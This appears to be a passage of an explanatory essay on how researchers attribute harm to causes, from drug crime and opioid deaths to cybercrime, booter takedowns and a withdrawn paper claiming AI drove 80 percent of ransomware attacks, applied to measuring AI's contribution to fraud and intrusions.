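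The Beckley Foundation (2016), a British organisation that studies drug policy, concluded that many claims overstate both how much crime drug use causes and how precisely anyone knows it. One problem is that prisoners who say they needed money for drugs may be making an excuse. MacCoun and colleagues think heroin users probably do commit crimes to pay for drugs, because their offending rises in periods of heavy use and falls while they receive methadone, a substitute supplied by a clinic. This is better evidence than the prisoners' answers because it compares the same people at different times.

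Even honest answers don't give the attributable fraction. Using the 27 percent as that fraction sets R to infinity in the formula, which assumes that none of those robberies would have happened without drugs. A man who commits 20 robberies a year while addicted might have committed 12 anyway. If he were typical, R would be 20/12, and the attributable fraction would be about 11 percent.

Samples of prisoners also leave out offenders who were never caught. The criminologist Alex Stevens argued in 2007 that this biases estimates of drug-related crime, because nobody knows how much crime uncaught offenders commit or how many of them use drugs. If drug users committed 30 percent of burglaries but were twice as likely as other burglars to be caught for each one, they would account for 46 percent of the burglaries that police solve. In fraud, data on caught offenders could easily understate the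 share of crime that involves AI, if gangs that use AI are better organised and harder to catch.

The fractions of harm attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100 percent. If a fraud succeeds only because the gang had both a cloned voice and stolen bank records, removing either would have prevented it. An analyst of AI and an analyst of data breaches would each count the whole loss. Both would be right, but a government that added their figures would count the loss twice.

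### Death certificates that name no drug

Like drug-related crimes, overdose deaths can be miscounted, even though there is a body and often a toxicology test. About a fifth of American death certificates for drug overdoses in 2014 did not name a specific drug. Official counts of opioid deaths left these cases out, although many of them must have involved opioids.

In 2017, the economist Christopher Ruhm published a correction for death certificates that didn't name the drug involved. He used the certificates that did name a drug to estimate how the chance of opioid involvement varied with the characteristics of the person and the place. He then used those estimates to give each unspecified death a probability of having involved an opioid. For 2014, the corrected death rate was 24 percent higher than the reported rate for opioids and 22 percent higher for heroin.

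The correction hardly changed the national trend for opioids as a whole. Between 2008 and 2014, the death rate rose by about 2.5 per 100,000 people with or without it. For heroin, the rise was 2.3 before correction and 2.7 after. The correction changed the trends in individual states much more. Reported figures greatly understated the growth of opioid deaths in Pennsylvania and Indiana, and greatly overstated it in Ohio, Kentucky and Florida, among others.

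Better record-keeping can distort a state's trend in opioid deaths, just as a rising reporting rate distorts fraud figures. If a state trains its coroners and the share of opioid deaths whose certificates name a drug rises from 60 to 90 percent, reported opioid deaths rise by half even if the true number stays the same. National figures can still look right, because some states' certificates improve while others' get worse.

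Ruhm's correction works only if deaths without a named drug resemble other deaths of similar people in similar places. That could fail if, for example, coroners with small budgets skip the tests that would detect less common drugs. But unlike fraud researchers, Ruhm could see which certificates were incomplete and had tens of thousands of complete ones to learn from. A complaint without the FBI's AI label could mean that the scammer used no AI, that the victim didn't know, or that the victim didn't think to mention it. Adding "don't know" as an answer would at least separate the last two from a definite no. To estimate the rest, analysts would still need a set of cases with reliable answers, which a random audit could provide.

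### When one drug became harder to misuse

The best evidence on what a single drug adds to total harm comes from a change to OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller. People who misused it often crushed the pills and snorted or injected the powder to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve.

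The new pills reached every state at the same time, so researchers could not compare states that had them with states that didn't. In a 2018 paper, Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand, according to a national survey of drug use. They used the same design as the study of Apple's tracking change, with earlier misuse in place of the share of iPhones.

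Misuse of OxyContin fell most in the states where it had been most common. But heroin deaths also rose most in those states, starting soon after the reformulation. Alpert and colleagues estimated that the reformulation could explain as much as 80 percent of the roughly threefold rise in heroin deaths that followed. Like the national savings estimate for Apple's change, this figure depends on the assumption that there was no effect in places with no earlier exposure.

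In a 2019 study, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power used the timing more directly, estimating from the data when each trend changed instead of fixing the date in advance. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths grew more in places where people had previously had more access to both heroin and prescription opioids. The researchers found no overall reduction in deaths from heroin and prescription opioids combined. They estimated that for each prescription opioid death the new pills prevented, there was one additional heroin death.

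Other events could account for part of this. Florida began to shut down clinics that sold painkillers freely around the same time, and a growing supply of cheap heroin would have caused the most deaths where the most people were already dependent on opioids. Neither matches the timing as closely as the reformulation does. The finding that replacement was one-for-one is less certain than the finding that many people switched, because a small net change in deaths in either direction would be hard to detect.

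A researcher who counted only deaths from prescription opioids would have called the new pills a success. Suppose a hypothetical region had 100 deaths from prescription opioids and 50 from heroin before the new pills replaced the old ones, then 60 from prescription opioids and 90 from heroin afterward. Deaths from prescription opioids fell by 40 percent, but total deaths stayed at 150. Although the old pills were involved in many deaths, removing them prevented almost no deaths in the short run.

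OxyContin's launch in 1996 still seems to have caused many deaths, even though its partial removal in 2010 could not reverse the harm. By then it had been on sale for 14 years, and many of the people who switched to heroin might never have become dependent without it. Later work by several of the same economists found that overdose deaths after the launch grew much more slowly in a few states where Purdue had marketed OxyContin less because strict prescription rules made doctors reluctant to use it.

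Marginal uplift compares the present with a world in which offenders never had AI, so estimating it is more like studying OxyContin's launch than its reformulation. Tightening AI safeguards would be a shock like the reformulation, and it could show how much gangs depend on AI today. But if AI had already helped a gang recruit staff, build up mule accounts and learn which stories work on victims, the gang might lose AI and keep most of its income. Researchers who saw little change in fraud could then wrongly conclude that AI had never added much.

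Economists could see the move to heroin because death certificates recorded both kinds of overdose. To find out whether a gang stopped committing fraud after an AI company banned it, researchers would have to measure all fraud against the people it targeted, including fraud committed with another company's model, a downloaded model or more human callers.

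## Cybercrime: earlier disputes over cost and cause

Long before ChatGPT, governments wanted to know how much crime computers were causing, and some of the answers they got were very unreliable. In February 2011, a report written for the UK Cabinet Office by Detica, part of the defence company BAE, estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, about 1.8 percent of GDP. Companies supposedly bore £21 billion of this through espionage and stolen business secrets. Few experts believed the estimate. The Ministry of Defence then asked a group of researchers which figures were known, which could be reasonably estimated and which were guesses.

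### Four kinds of cost

In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues replied with a framework that separates four amounts. The Ohio teacher's $40,000 loss can illustrate them.

- Criminal revenue is what offenders take in, before their expenses. Here it is $40,000.
- Direct losses are what the victim suffers. They include the $40,000, any overdraft charges, and her time and distress.
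- Indirect losses fall on society because a type of crime exists, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. If fear of such scams keeps people away from honest online brokers, the lost business belongs here.
- Defence costs are what everyone spends on prevention, including the inconvenience to customers whose genuine payments a bank delays.

The cost to society is the sum of the last three. Adding criminal revenue would count the stolen money twice.

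These amounts can differ greatly. The network of infected computers behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spam prevention probably cost over $1 billion. The researchers' worldwide estimates show a similar pattern for other crimes.

| Item | Kind of cost | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tax fraud | Direct loss | $125 billion |
| Online payment card fraud | Direct loss | $4.2 billion |
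| Sales that merchants lose through fear of payment fraud | Indirect loss | $20 billion |
| Phishing of online bank customers | Direct loss | $320 million |
| Users cleaning up infected computers | Indirect loss | $10 billion |
| Antivirus software | Defence cost | $3.4 billion |

Many of the worldwide figures were scaled up from British figures using Britain's share of the world economy, so they are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Anderson and colleagues refused to print totals because they expected people to quote them without the caveats.

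By the framework's standard, most estimates of AI's effect on fraud are incomplete because they count only stolen money. Suppose banks spend $50 million on checks against cloned voices, and the checks stop every such scam. AI has caused no direct loss but has still cost $50 million. The spending wouldn't prove that the threat was large, though, because banks might have been reacting to alarming headlines.

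### What changed by 2019

Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found little overall change. Tax and welfare fraud still cost the typical citizen hundreds of dollars a year, payment fraud tens of dollars, and purely computer-based crimes tens of cents.

Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for much more by card and online. Computing's *Online banking fraud has doubled since 2011, claim Cambridge University security researchers* (2019) mentioned only the increase in its headline. Counts of AI scams also need to be compared with total activity. If people take twice as many video calls, twice as many fake ones may not mean that each call is riskier.

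Some crimes shrank for reasons that had little to do with policing. Criminals used to break into companies' telephone exchanges and resell the calls. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a talk by one of the researchers, gave worldwide losses from fraud on these exchanges as $4.96 billion in the first study and $3.88 billion in the second. Calls had become so cheap that reselling them was hardly worthwhile, and most of the remaining fraud involved calls to premium-rate numbers.

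Business email compromise grew fastest. Complaints to the FBI's centre rose from 2,417 in 2014 to 20,373 in 2018, and losses rose from $226 million to $1.3 billion. If that eightfold rise in complaints had happened after 2022, many people would have blamed chatbots. Complaints in 2025 were only 22 percent higher than in 2018, although losses had grown by more. In 2019, Clayton predicted that in the short term deepfakes and AI would "sound very scary", but the big money would still be in tax, welfare and VAT fraud.

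### Old crime by a new channel

Welfare fraud shows how a crime can become cybercrime without becoming more common. Britain planned to take all benefit claims online in 2013, so everyone who lied about their income or a partner would be committing fraud by computer. But fraud took about 0.8 percent of benefit spending, almost the same as a few years earlier, when people claimed in person. In the formula for the attributable fraction, p was heading for 100 percent while R stayed close to 1, so the fraction attributable to computers was close to zero. AI-involved fraud could likewise grow without an increase in total fraud if offenders come to use chatbots as routinely as everyone else does.

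Cyber-enabled fraud is the kind of fraud that existed before computers but now uses them. It is new crime only to the extent that offenders would have stolen less without computers. Salesmen were selling worthless investments by telephone long before the internet, and one of them might have reached the Ohio teacher. Without the internet, a gang on another continent would have found it much harder to reach her. Her loss could therefore be new crime even though this type of fraud is old, unless a local swindler would have taken the same savings.

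Burglary and vehicle theft have fallen substantially in England and Wales, while fraud has become one of the most common crimes. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* found that about half of all property crime was online, by both volume and value, and concluded that crime had been "merely moving online" rather than falling.

Victim surveys support the first of these findings much better than the second. The crime survey in England and Wales did not originally count fraud. The first official estimates, in 2016, added 5.8 million offences, according to Silicon UK, of which 3.8 million were fraud and 2 million were computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses. There is no comparable figure for the 1990s, so we can't tell whether total property crime stayed level as burglary fell.

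It is even less certain that the same people switched. Burglary and car theft peaked in the mid-1990s, when few British homes had internet access, so online crime can't have started the decline. Better locks and car immobilisers are more natural explanations for the early decline. Burglars also need different skills from fraudsters and, unlike them, have to live near their victims. It is more plausible that some teenagers who would once have stolen cars now start with online crime. To test this, researchers would have to follow successive generations of offenders, including the many fraudsters who never get caught.

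Types of online crime don't all rise together. The ONS reported that computer misuse fell by 21 percent to 966,000 offences in the year to March 2019, but found evidence of a rising trend in fraud. Researchers studying AI have survey estimates of fraud from before ChatGPT, whereas the people who argued about crime moving online had none from before the internet.

### Attacks that sensors can count

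Cybercrime researchers have had more success with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many of their customers are young people attacking rivals in online games. Booters let people with almost no technical skill launch attacks years before chatbots could help them.

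*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) tested whether police action reduced the attacks. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured servers, which send a much larger reply to the victim. The researchers used data from decoy servers that pose as these servers and log each attempt to use them. They grouped packets aimed at the same victim into one event, which ended once 15 minutes passed without another packet. They counted the event as an attack if at least one decoy had received more than five packets.

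The researchers also collected the running totals that booters display to impress customers. Booters can inflate these totals, so the researchers checked them for signs of fabrication and excluded one site whose counts were regularly multiples of 1,000. The two sources were only moderately correlated (0.47), but showed large drops at the same times.

The researchers then fitted an interrupted time series model to the decoys' weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019:

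expected attacks = exp(constant + growth × week + month effect + Easter effect + event effects)

Attacks grew by about 1 percent a week (a coefficient of 0.010). The coefficient for the FBI's operation in December 2018 was −0.393, and exp(−0.393) is 0.675, so attacks were about 32 percent below the expected level while the effect lasted.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
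| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, with three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues found the dips first and then looked for events that matched, so the usual significance tests would overstate the evidence for a link. Still, chance is a poor explanation for all five matches. Their timeline has 12 dated events in the modelled period of about 150 weeks, so a dip starting at random would have roughly a one-in-four chance of falling within three weeks after one of them, and five such matches would be rare. The researchers remain cautious because something they didn't know about could have caused any particular dip.

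Differences between countries strengthen the case. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe, but attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent, probably in revenge on the Dutch police who led the operation. Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts, shown only in the UK, warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. On an index that starts at 100 in June 2016, the slope of attacks on the UK fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign. The slope for the United States rose from 5.3 to 6.8 over the same period, so a worldwide slowdown can't explain the British change.

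A larger police operation had a shorter-lived effect. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the seizure of 49 booter domains on 14 December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. They estimate that the first wave cut attacks by 20 to 40 percent for at most six weeks, though their model coefficients imply a wider range of 13 to 43 percent, depending on the data set. The second wave had no clear effect. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but with far fewer visitors.

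Even the first wave's effect may be smaller than it looks. Two of the four data sets also show a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

The seizures came two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so a study of AI could mistake their effect for ChatGPT's. An analyst who looked for a change in the trend at the release, with data only to January 2023 and no knowledge of the police operation, might have concluded that AI reduces denial-of-service attacks.

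Attribution was easier here than it is for fraud, mainly because the decoys record an attack as it happens, so nobody has to notice it, report it or guess how the attacker did it. The police also acted on known dates, and the number of attacks could change within days, whereas offenders have taken up AI gradually.

Sensors also miss some attacks. Webstresser's own logs show that the decoys recorded about 97 percent of some kinds of reflected attack but only a third of the total. After the 2018 operation, the decoys' count levelled off, while the booters' own totals began growing again from March 2019. The researchers think booters were switching to direct attacks from hijacked computers, which the decoys can't detect. Anyone who had only the decoy data would have mistaken this switch for a success of the operation. Researchers can discover such errors when they have logs and several independent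 sources, but they can rarely do so with fraud complaints.

### The 80 percent ransomware claim

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) stated that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks. The working paper came from the MIT Sloan School of Management's cybersecurity group and the company Safe Security, which employed two of the four authors.

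To get this figure, the paper labels whole gangs as AI users and counts every attack by those gangs, rather than checking each attack for signs of AI. If a gang had used a chatbot for a single ransom note, all its attacks that year would count as AI-enabled.

The paper gives the share as 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83 percent. Its tables show that ten named gangs carried out those 2,811 attacks in 2024, and that eight of the gangs carried out 2,272 of them. The percentage is therefore the eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' attacks, not AI's share of all ransomware. Another table describes all ten gangs as associated with AI, so the same method would have given 100 percent.

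The evidence for the labels is also thin. For the gang Akira, which accounts for 314 of the attacks, the paper cites a web page warning that the gang was ready to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. It also presents WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that relied on known weaknesses in Windows.

Even if every label were right, the paper's data would give little reason to think AI increased the number of attacks. The eight gangs carried out 2,262 attacks in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024. The number might have fallen without AI, or AI might have made the attacks more damaging, but the paper doesn't test either possibility.

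The claim became stronger as people repeated it. The paper's more careful passages attribute the attacks to gangs that use AI, but Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had powered the attacks themselves and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, ridiculed the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Beaumont also objected that Safe Security sells an AI product and was using the paper to promote it. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in autumn 2025 and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

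Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that companies investigating break-ins keep finding the classic routes, such as stolen passwords and devices without security updates. This is good evidence that the routes haven't changed much, but it doesn't show that attackers didn't use AI, which could have helped to write the program that stole the password or to search the files afterwards.

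### What logs can show about AI

After a break-in, a company's logs may show which accounts the intruder used, which commands they ran and what they copied. Very fast or regular commands suggest automation, but attackers used automated scripts long before language models. Tidy comments in a malicious program suggest a chatbot wrote it, though a person could have written them. Investigators have much better evidence of AI use if the program contains instructions for a language model or contacts an AI service while it runs.

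The AI company's records can show whether its model took part. They may contain the attacker's requests, the model's answers and, if the model was operating tools, the commands it issued. If the victim's logs show the same commands at the same times, the model almost certainly took part. Without the company's help, investigators may see only the commands. If the attacker ran a downloaded model, the only such record may be on the attacker's own computer.

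In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal data from dozens of victims, according to Mugglehead. In cases like this and the later ShinyHunters theft, the company's records can link AI use to a particular intrusion, which labeling a whole gang as AI-enabled can't do. But the records don't show what the same people would have done without AI.

There still seems to be no published series that counts confirmed AI use across a representative set of intrusions. Investigators mostly see victims who can afford to hire them. The cases that AI companies choose to publish can't show a trend in intrusions, just as they can't show one in scams.

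If a model breaks into a simulated company network, the test shows that it can do the technical work under those conditions, but doesn't measure how much cybercrime would result. Hughes and colleagues use an account of how criminal businesses grow in which getting past the skill barrier is only an early step. The businesses then face bottlenecks, defenders and competition for victims.

Current models can carry out far more of an intrusion by themselves than 2025 models could, so findings from earlier attacks may not hold for long. But showing that AI has increased harm requires comparing the number of intrusions, or the damage they cause, with what would have happened without AI. Test results and companies' lists of cases don't provide that comparison.
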